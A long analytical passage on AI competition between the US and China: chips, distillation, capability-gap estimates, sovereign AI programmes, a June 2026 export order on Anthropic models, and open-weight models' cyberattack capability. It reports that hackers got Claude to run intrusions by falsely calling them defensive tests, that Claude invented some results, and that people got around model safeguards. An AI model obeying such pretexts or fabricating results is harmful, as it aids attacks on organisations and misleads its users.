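Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained its model LongCat-2.0 only on Chinese chips. A finished model carries no reliable trace of the hardware that trained it, so outsiders would need purchase records, training logs or a visit to the data centre to check the claim. Even if it is true, one successful run would not show that China can make enough chips for all its developers. VOA quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, as saying that the Chinese chip industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on systems built around its Ascend chips, and Triolo expects it to be clear in 2027 whether such systems can sustain long runs at close to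 Western performance. A researcher at a large Chinese technology company, cited by The Information, was more pessimistic. The researcher considers it difficult or impossible to train a frontier model on domestic chips, because they are a generation or two behind Nvidia's and buyers wait months for them.

### What distillation may have contributed

Chinese developers also draw on American models through distillation. A developer can train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers and any visible reasoning and actions, or have the stronger model grade the weaker one's attempts and train on the grades. This requires only an account, so controlling chips and protecting model weights do not prevent it.

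In February 2026 Anthropic publicly alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It said Moonshot's exchanges focused on agentic reasoning and tool use. That month OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs and bypass its access restrictions, and Google reported similar attempts on its Gemini models. Anthropic says that when it banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, and that a single reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and hid distillation among ordinary requests. In September Anthropic raised its count to nearly 200 million exchanges, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Alibaba's share at 151 million.

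Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance. It told China's *National Business Daily* in July that the gains came from original changes to the architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot could have trained on Claude's outputs even if that claim is true. Neither Moonshot nor Z.ai immediately answered the reporters' questions about the newer allegations.

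The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what the developers gained, because an exchange might be a single line of text or hours of programming work. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefits are very uneven. A laboratory with no training system for some skill can improve rapidly by copying a leader's outputs, but most distillation is routine cleaning and processing of data. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be (2026)*, written by a researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that itself distils models, describes the copied outputs as starter material. It attributes the large gains to later reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. A developer needs its own compute for that. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought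 that distillation alone could not explain K3's results.

The American companies know how much text left their servers but not how the accused companies used it. The accused companies do know, but they have an interest in a small estimate of how much distillation contributed, while the American companies have a commercial interest in a large one. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, reasonably asks policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they lock in new restrictions.

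The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that distillation shortens the American laboratories' lead over Chinese ones by about 6.5 months, ChinaTalk reports. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the compute the Chinese rent abroad. From the past relation between compute and capability, IFP infers that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, but the observed lead is about half that. IFP based its estimate of the effect of distillation partly on experiments DeepSeek published with its R1 model.

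The 13-month figure follows from three growth rates. Each year, spending on a frontier run grows about 3.5-fold, hardware becomes about 1.3 times cheaper, and methods improve threefold on the lowest estimate. Together these multiply the leader's effective compute by about 13.7 a year, so it grows sixteenfold in 12.7 months. A follower that used the same methods with a sixteenth of the compute would therefore be about 13 months behind.

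The result is sensitive to the compute ratio. A Federal Reserve analysis of October 2025, cited by Just Security, gave the United States 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14 per cent, a ratio of 5.3. With that ratio the same calculation gives 7.6 months, which is close to the observed gap and leaves almost none of it to be explained by distillation. The comparison between laboratories seems more relevant than the one between countries, but it should count only the compute each laboratory uses for research and training. American companies use much of theirs to serve customers. Moonshot ran short of capacity soon after K3's release and put new subscribers on a waiting list, so it may devote an unusually large share to training. The true ratio for training may therefore be smaller than 16, and distillation's contribution smaller than 6.5 months.

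Distillation is also only one way a follower benefits from a leader, as Denain and Wu pointed out. ChinaTalk calls the whole effect "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind one another, and adds that a follower can wait until specialised training data becomes cheap. Epoch AI gives an example that involved no copying of outputs. Google DeepMind published little about how it built AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting protein shapes, yet a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release. Blocking distillation would leave these other advantages in place.

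### Measuring the gap

A model's lag is the time since the frontier first reached that model's level of capability. Measuring it requires a common scale of capability and a date for each model. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) provides the scale. It estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then finds the level of ability that best fits all of a model's results. A model can be scored without results on every benchmark, and hard benchmarks count for more than easy ones.

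On this index, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months, and that every model at the frontier in that period was American. From the results then available, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3 (90 per cent interval 153.9 to 158.2), which placed it between two American models released 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier. Lines fitted to each country's leading models gave a lag of 6.1 months. By November, *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) listed K3 at 157.4. The frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the higher score would shorten the lag by about a month and a half. Estimates of K3's lag therefore range from about three to six months.

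Changing the index alters the estimate even more. Using the Artificial Analysis index, which gives heavy weight to agentic work and short programming tasks, scaling01 put K3 only about a month and a half behind. A Chinese laboratory that concentrates on these skills will look nearly level on that index, but further behind on mathematics or on breaking into computer systems. The British and American government institutes found the gap in breaking into computer systems in tests that The Decoder describes.

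Some reports express the gap as a percentage. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 put it at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global (2026), and the state-owned China Daily put it at around 3 per cent in October (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). How far behind this puts China depends on the scale. On the ECI, 3 per cent of a score of 160 is 4.8 points, or about four months of progress at the frontier's recent speed.

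The estimates published since October 2026 still place China behind. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind, and ChinaTalk puts them six to seven. ChinaTalk adds about two months because American companies often use their best models internally long before releasing them, whereas Chinese companies tend to release quickly. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that the gap may widen to nine months.

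| Estimate | Date | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average on the ECI | since 2023 | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| scaling01, K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| scaling01, K3 on the ECI | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01, national trends on the ECI | July 2026 | 6.1 |
| Ahmed, possible future gap | November 2026 | up to 9 |
| 80,000 Hours, best Chinese models | December 2026 | 6.5 |
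| ChinaTalk, public releases | December 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| ChinaTalk, with unreleased American models | December 2026 | about 9 |

### Why a lag is not a waiting time

A five-month lag means that the leader took five months to get from China's current level to today's frontier. China could take more or less time to cover the same distance, depending on how fast it progresses.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 estimates its ECI score at 161, well above K3's. Mythos did not affect K3's measured lag, because K3 matched models that came out before Mythos. The lag would still have been about five months if Mythos had scored 200.

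To estimate the wait, scaling01 extended each laboratory's trend until it reached 161. Moonshot, which had been gaining 13.8 points a year, would get there in late December 2026, 8.6 months after Mythos appeared. Z.ai would take 8.8 months, and China as a whole would take 11. Anthropic's scores had been rising by 25 points a year with Mythos included, so the 5.5-point gap between K3 and Mythos equals less than three months of progress for Anthropic and nearly five for Moonshot. A lag measured at the leader's pace therefore understates the wait when the leader is improving faster than the follower.

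These forecasts assume that Chinese laboratories keep up their earlier pace, but developments in late 2026 give reason to doubt that they will. K3 was still the highest-scoring Chinese model on the November list, and its score was not close to 161. The Business Times, citing a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, reported that the company's next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to around the middle of 2027. If no other Chinese model reaches the level of Mythos before then, the delay will be about 14 months, almost three times the lag measured in July.

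### Did the controls fail or work?

The case that the controls failed is that, after four years of them, a Chinese company was about half a year behind the frontier. Chinese developers responded to the restrictions with stockpiles, smuggled chips, front companies and rented foreign data centres, and some carried their training data to Southeast Asia in person. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that the ease of renting abroad makes part of the export restrictions pointless. Scarcity may even have helped Moonshot, which built its own software for using chips efficiently because it had too few, as Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind points out. If the aim is to keep a fixed capability out of a government's hands, half a year is very little. In the model from *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, with future harm discounted at 10 per cent a year, an average delay of seven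 months prevents about 6 per cent of the harm, and one of 13.5 months about 10 per cent.

The opposing argument is that the controls worked to the extent that they were enforced. China has talented researchers, yet no Chinese model has led the ECI since at least 2023. All accounts of K3's hardware indicate that it relied on American chips, and it may also have relied on the outputs of American models. ChinaTalk estimates that without any drafting China would be 13 or 14 months behind. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, because capacity within China could not make up the shortfall. A lasting gap has some value in military competition, where the size of the gap matters more than any fixed level of capability. Anthropic, which campaigns for tighter controls, warns that China could overtake the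 United States using American compute.

The evidence supports the second case better on one important point. Moonshot did not face an effective chip embargo, so K3 does not show that a state can rebuild frontier AI under one. It shows that a state with good engineers can exploit leaks in an embargo to stay within a year of the leader. Still, nobody has shown that the United States can close the leaks, and a government estimating what its controls will achieve has to account for the ones it will fail to close. For planning purposes, the claim that controls only delay China holds, with a delay of between half a year and a little over a year.

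The rule of November 2026 should provide a better test. If Moonshot's releases slow down after February 2027 while American companies keep their pace, Moonshot was relying heavily on rented foreign chips, and the earlier controls were weak mainly because they left renting legal. If K4 arrives on time and close to the frontier, Chinese companies have either found other foreign chips or learned to do without them. To know which, investigators would have to establish what chips K4 used, and that evidence is also missing for K3.

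American companies tightened their defences against distillation in the same months, which complicates the test. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers can harvest 90 to 99 per cent less data, though it expects them to find ways round the new safeguards. One source blames such safeguards for part of the delay to Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, which missed its planned November release. A longer gap in 2027 could therefore come from either the chip controls or the safeguards against distillation.

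But their effects should differ in timing and kind. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the loss of distilled data to affect post-training first, slowing the smaller updates that companies release between flagships. He expects the loss of rented chips to affect the large pre-training runs behind the flagships. According to Triolo, Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips, while others train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. If Moonshot and Alibaba fall behind the others, the chip rule is the more likely cause. A slowdown in agentic coding across all of them would suggest the loss of distilled data.

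The strongest evidence that China can rebuild frontier AI without American help would be a model trained entirely on Chinese chips, with hardware records that outsiders could check, that trailed the frontier by no more than K3 did. LongCat-2.0 would be a candidate if Meituan allowed such a check. Until a model meets this standard, the claim that chip controls can only delay China rests on the assumption that China will keep getting around them or that Huawei and its rivals will catch up.

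## States that cannot train a frontier model, and the June 2026 US export order

China stayed within a year of the frontier because it had almost everything that training requires and could get the missing chips through gaps in the American controls. Most governments start with far less. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey call the United States and China producer states, because firms there train the frontier models, and all other countries dependent states. The argument from training capacity assumes that some states can assemble the chips, power, money and people for a frontier training run. If only two can, controls may be able to deny a capability to most governments, as they can to a terrorist group.

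### Where the chips and the models are

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed projects to build computing power, models or datasets at home. The August 2026 edition, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, reports that the United States and China have 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI. The figure comes from a count of large clusters that Epoch AI published in June 2025, and it roughly agrees with the Federal Reserve's estimate. Epoch counted chips by location, regardless of who controls them. American cloud companies run some of the machines in other countries, so the remaining 10 per cent probably overstates what other governments have available.

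The best models are even more concentrated. Using the index's April edition, Woodward and Rogoyski reported that all fifty top-ranked models came from the two countries. By August, CNAS had softened this to "virtually all", after consulting a public leaderboard at the end of July. Pablo Chavez, who co-wrote the index, says in Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* that the French company Mistral comes closest to being a frontier developer of open-weight models outside the two countries.

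Other governments are trying to catch up. The index contained one project in January 2023 and 184, in 67 countries, by mid-2026, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). More than three-fifths of the projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. A project without a foreign partner can still depend on a foreign supplier. For example, the South Korean model A.X K1 lists only Korean partners, but its developer trained it on Nvidia chips. The rise in the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner, from 31 to 37 per cent between April and August, therefore does not necessarily show a move towards independence. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any computing project outside China doing without American technology in the near term.

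### What the national programmes have built

A.X K1 gives a good idea of what a national model costs, because the index records how it was trained. SK Telecom, a Korean mobile operator, led a consortium that included two universities, with government support. The company ran 1,024 and later 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips for about 73 days, or between 1.8 and 2.7 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, renting that much computing would cost $3.6 million to $5.4 million. The model has 33 billion active weights and learned from about 10 trillion tokens, so by the rule of thumb applied to K3, the run took some 2 × 10^24 operations, about as many as the hypothetical group with $5 million could rent.

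So pre-training a state-backed model cost no more than a wealthy cult could pay. The consortium's advantages over a cult were that it could order 1,500 advanced chips in its own name, recruit openly, and try again if a run failed. At this scale, being a state helps mainly with legality and organisation. South Korea, unlike a cult, could also have spent far more.

The United Arab Emirates has spent far more, and its AI programme is one of the richest in the world, but it relies on American chips and, for a flagship model, on Chinese weights. It has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and it agreed a framework with the United States for a campus that would draw five gigawatts of power. Abu Dhabi's government cloud, run by the American company Oracle, has a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In return for close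 ties to the United States, the UAE accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. It has produced its own family of open-weight models, called Falcon. However, Consensus Drift points out that K2-Think, a reasoning model released in September 2025 by an Abu Dhabi university and the local company G42, is built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

The European Union has money and engineers but must import its AI chips. Its InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion, some of it for four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a cluster that size at $3 billion to $5 billion, so five would cost at most $25 billion, which Europe can afford. Each would have five times as many chips as the Alibaba cluster that may have trained Kimi K3, so on paper one gigafactory could train a model of that class. But European industry pays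 about twice the American price for electricity, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI already has some 550,000 processors in its Colossus 2 cluster.

The European plans also lack firm financing. The Commission's June 2026 technology package plans for €422 billion of investment over a decade in semiconductors, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the Commission has not confirmed where the money will come from. Only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard. Mistral, whose models trail the American ones, was reportedly in talks in June to raise $3.5 billion.

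India has 11 projects, more than any other country, and more modest aims. The government supports Sarvam, which trains models on Indian languages for use in health care and education. A supercomputer set up in India in 2026 uses American chips and Emirati funding. Japan and the UAE together account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed sovereign AI investment, but the totals include announced plans as well as money already spent, so they overstate what either country has in place. Japan funds selected domestic models and backup computing capacity.

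India, Japan, Germany and South Korea also have projects that train models from scratch and aim at the frontier. CNAS finds that all the national models trained from scratch lag far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights, which is fewer than Kimi K3 has active at any one time.

Keeping skilled people is a further difficulty, because they can move abroad and foreign firms can buy their companies. DeepMind began in London, but Google's parent company owns it, and Woodward and Rogoyski count its best models as American products. They estimate that research staff make up a quarter to half of the cost of developing a frontier model. Talent may be getting easier to keep, since the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, according to Stanford figures they cite.

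A rich dependent state could probably meet every requirement except chips, and the US government has a large say in who gets those. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave eighteen close allies preferential access, gave countries under an arms embargo almost none, and capped imports of computing power for everyone else. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before its main obligations took effect. If the rule had stayed in force, US licensing officials would have decided which countries in the capped group could train a frontier model.

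### Eighteen days in June 2026

States that cannot train a frontier model mostly rent access to one, and the US export order of June 2026 showed them how quickly a producer state can end that access. Anthropic had limited its new model Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to approved organisations. A few days before the order, it made Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards against such uses, generally available.

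Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the administration that his company had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the government had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused. The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic's most advanced AI models* notes that Anthropic did not mention any refusal.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company could provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including foreign citizens on its own staff in the United States. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the department warned that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users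 from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Although it complied, Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow flaw was no reason to recall a product available to hundreds of millions of people.

Before the order, export controls on AI had covered chips and, under a short-lived 2025 rule, model weights. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), finds no precedent for treating remote use of a model as an export. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on a remote server was not an export, and a bill then before Congress would have given it the power it now claimed. The regulation cited in the letter concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but the order covered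 all countries. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

Allied governments lost access along with private users. Many had spent months arranging for their departments, banks and companies to use Mythos. The order exempted nobody, not even Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States in the Five Eyes partnership. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release and now could not use the model. The European Union's cybersecurity agency had just negotiated access to Mythos 5, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The Economist concluded that the allies were in the same position as Russia, China or Iran.

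At the G7 summit in Évian that week, President Macron made what he called a forceful plea for the United States not to keep advanced AI to itself, Newsday (2026) reports. He also discussed with other leaders and the heads of the AI companies how allies might get access through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. The exemption covered only Mythos 5, and the partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. A letter of 30 June then removed the licence requirement for both models (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), and on 1 July Anthropic began to restore access to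 Fable 5 with tighter safeguards.

The order did little to keep a capability from hostile states. Anthropic, which had an interest in the result, found that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. Katie Moussouris, an independent specialist in software vulnerabilities who read Amazon's paper, judged that the techniques mainly helped defenders. Hackers can also buy American identities on the black market to open accounts. The concern about Mythos itself had a stronger basis. The vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee said the head of the National Security Agency had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. But Anthropic had not released Mythos to the public, and the order took it away from allied defenders approved to use it.

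The eighteen-day cutoff was too short to show whether an ally could rebuild what it had lost. The Economist recalls a longer one from nuclear history. In 1946 Congress ended nuclear cooperation with every other country, including Britain, which had shared its early weapons research. Britain built its own bomb, and full cooperation then resumed. The cutoff delayed a capable ally by some years, as the argument from training capacity predicts. But Britain could get uranium and build reactors without American permission, while a British equivalent of Fable would need American chips. Anton Leicht asked whether an administration that had just refused its allies Fable would sell them enough chips to train an unrestricted copy.

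The allies have some leverage. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for the machines that print advanced chips, and Germany, Japan and South Korea also supply essential parts of the industry. An American embargo on all these allies would put the supply of American chips at risk. Helen Toner thinks the June approach cannot last, because so many foreigners work at American AI companies. Woodward and Rogoyski, however, expect governments to reuse a tool that has worked once, and they cite reports that other American developers now let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. They also point out that Europe, Russia and China each built a satellite navigation system because the United States could switch off GPS. The same distrust will probably drive spending on sovereign AI, even if the United States never issues another such order.

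### Russia, Iran and North Korea

The United States has never intended to sell AI chips to Iran or North Korea, and it has cut off Russia since the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. There are few reliable public figures on how many chips the three countries have. Russia is the best placed of the three. In 2021 its search company Yandex had a cluster of about 1,600 Nvidia A100s, roughly as many chips as SK Telecom used, though from an older generation. Yandex and the state-controlled bank Sberbank have both trained Russian-language models. Iran has good engineering universities but no developer ranked near the frontier.

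North Korea could pay for a frontier training run but would struggle to find the chips, a reliable electricity supply and experienced engineers. According to the FBI, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, three times the $500 million used earlier as the cost of a frontier run. Smugglers could bring in some chips, as they have for China. But Chinese developers can also rent from domestic cloud companies with tens of thousands of processors, and neither Iran nor North Korea has a comparable cloud industry.

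All three have used foreign models in their operations. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts belonging to hacking groups linked to Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. The Russian group had asked about satellite communications and radar, and the Iranian and North Korean groups had asked for help with code and deceptive emails. OpenAI thought at the time that its models gave such groups only a small advantage.

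Later models can do more. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers told Claude, falsely, that it was doing defensive security tests, and had it carry out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about thirty companies and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic is the only source for this account. The hackers also had to check Claude's work because it invented some of its results. Even so, a group working for a state with its own frontier laboratories found it worthwhile to use an American model under false pretences. States without such laboratories, such as Russia, Iran and North Korea, have more reason to do the same.

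These three countries are much closer to a non-state group than to China in their ability to train models. They depend on models that others have trained, and controls on those models can keep frontier capabilities from them for years rather than months. Russia could probably repeat a run like SK Telecom's today, while North Korea might have to wait until such a run needs only a few hundred chips.

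These states differ from terrorist groups in most other respects. Their intelligence services can spend years trying to steal weights, and their hackers work at home without fear of arrest. Their weapons laboratories could put a model's advice into practice. They also have ties to China, which produces frontier models and could share one with any of them. Denying them a capability therefore takes better security than denying it to criminals, and it depends on Chinese as well as American decisions.

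### When last year's model is enough

Woodward and Rogoyski raise the objection that a determined state can always build last year's model. Nobody outside the two producer states has yet done so. The UAE, Japan and the European Union could all afford to, so they must lack chips, engineers or determination. Determination may be weak because it is cheaper to download a model as good as K3. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked accelerators to run K3, and Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a national facility for running models at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They also advise governments to store the weights themselves, because Washington was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models.

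An older or weaker model is enough for much of what governments do. Switzerland's model Apertus, which was trained from scratch, is well below the frontier, but the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents. According to CNAS, it does this better than Meta's Llama Scout, a stronger model in general. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should build smaller, more efficient models, and doubted that closing a gap of a few percentage points would be worth the cost of an all-out race.

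That advice works less well for cyber defence, where a slightly older model can be much less capable. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre tested public models on a simulated attack against a company network. The best model in early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best from eighteen months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65. A defender with the older model would have had little idea what an attacker with the newer one could do.

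Joint tests of K3 by the British and American government institutes show that a shorter lag matters too. On a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never gained full control of the program, while the most capable closed models did so on about twenty. In a simulated 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about twenty hours, K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models finished it six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less from those models. A state hacker who got around the safeguards would come closer to the full advantage over K3 that the tests measured.

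Older models can still sort security logs, review code and rank repairs by urgency. Woodward and Rogoyski call a trailing capability "a floor, not parity". They advise governments to test regularly whether critical services can switch from a rented frontier model to one run domestically, so that a cutoff like the one in June would weaken their defences but not remove them.

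## Released weights as a source of capability for groups that cannot train

Criminals, cults and terrorists can download the same open-weight models that dependent states can fall back on. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 under a custom licence that lets others run the model on their own hardware, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Anyone who downloads the weights has a better model than any developer outside the United States and China has built.

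Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control who uses the model, and anyone with the file can remove its safeguards. Licences do little to restrict use. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites Meta's open-weight models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly prohibited this.

As the argument from training capacity holds, a group that cannot train a model depends on the models others publish. But this dependence limits the group only if those models are much weaker than closed ones or too expensive to run.

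### How far open-weight models trail

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its capabilities index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the highest-scoring open-weight model, found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better, and measured the lag from that date. To judge significance, they resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated the scores, and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples.

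This test is generous, because an open model can pass it even when it is probably worse than the closed model. When the researchers required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, so K2.6 was at least five months behind on the strict test. On the generous test, it may have matched Gemini 3 Pro or a newer model, because the margin of error on each score is several points wide. The six-month figure is also closer to the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed American ones since 2023.

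Epoch's researchers think even six months could be too low an estimate of the gap between open and closed models. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* compares results on private and public tests. It finds a similar trend in both but concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That correction may be too large, because people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a model can perform worse there than on its developer's own servers.

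Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models separately for cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that usually take a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older.

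The lag was longer in simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack. GLM-5.2 got as far in them as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and because a model may stall either because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI estimates an overall lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

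AISI warns that the gap may not keep narrowing. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that the institute had recorded, and it was unclear whether open-weight models would match them as quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the best open model. An earlier study by Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder, put it at about 5.7 months. These estimates use different tests, so they cannot show whether the gap widened over the summer, but all are well under a year.

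### What Kimi K3 could do in an attack

In a preliminary joint assessment, the UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested whether K3 could exploit flaws in Chrome and break into a simulated company network (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

The Chrome test, ExploitBench, was developed by Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model a known flaw and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The lowest steps are reaching the faulty code and making the program crash, and the highest is running the attacker's own code. K3 scored 32 per cent. GLM-5.2, which CAISI had judged probably the strongest open-weight model at cyberattacks when it was released, scored 24 per cent. The best closed models reached the top step on about half of the flaws, but K3 never reached it, so its entire score came from partial progress. An attacker using K3 would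 still have needed a skilled person to complete the attack.

K3 did better on the simulated network, where it finished one attempt in ten and got six steps further on average than GLM-5.2. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

Those conditions leave out much of what a real attacker faces. The evaluators supplied the foothold, the network had no defenders or defensive software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The designers had also built in a path to the end. The comparison with other models is limited too, because the way K3 was hosted let the institutes run only a few tests. Their estimate of its overall cyber capability therefore rests on ExploitBench's 41 tasks and has a wide margin of error.

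The closed models were tested with their safeguards off, which is appropriate for comparing capability. But in practice a closed model may refuse a criminal's request, and its provider may record the request and close the account. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so it may be the better tool for someone who cannot get around the closed models' safeguards, despite its lower score.

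K3 was not the best open-weight model for long. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which by the company's own figures scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, against 78.0 for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai also reported that its model scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on a test of finding flaws rather than exploiting them.

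Independent evidence of GLM-5.3's ability to attack software came later from Epoch AI, which reported in October that the model had turned published repairs for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox repairs become public before the updates reach users. Attacking a repaired flaw is easier than finding an unknown one, because the repair shows where the flaw was. It also suits criminals with modest skills, because many people and organisations install updates late.

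### What it costs to run 2.8 trillion weights

Running K3 takes far less hardware than training it, though it still needs a lot, starting with memory. K3 uses only a small share of its weights for each fragment of text, but that share changes from one fragment to the next, so the chips have to hold all 2.8 trillion weights.

At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, the whole model takes up 5.6 terabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of fast memory, so 40 chips could just hold the weights, with no room left for the text the model is working on. Since chips usually come in servers of eight, the practical minimum is six servers. Storing the weights less precisely saves memory but usually lowers quality somewhat. The table gives the rent for 30 days at $2 per chip-hour, which is within the $1.50 to $3.00 range that Denain and Wu used for their estimates.

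| Storage per weight | Memory for the weights | H200 chips, in whole servers | Rent for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 5.6 TB | 48 | $69,000 |
| 8 bits | 2.8 TB | 24 | $35,000 |
| 4 bits | 1.4 TB | 16 | $23,000 |
| Moonshot's recommended minimum | | 64 | $92,000 |

Moonshot has not disclosed what K3 cost to train. If it trained the model for 100 days on the 20,000 chips that Alibaba reportedly leased to it, the rent at $2 per chip-hour would have been $96 million, about a thousand times the cost of running the model for a month on 64 chips at the same rate. This estimate excludes failed runs, experiments and salaries, which a group that downloads the model doesn't have to pay for either.

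The group with $5 million would have to wait two to four years before it could afford to train a model at the 2026 frontier. It could run K3 on 64 rented chips for that whole time and have about half a million dollars left. By then, several better models would also have been available to download.

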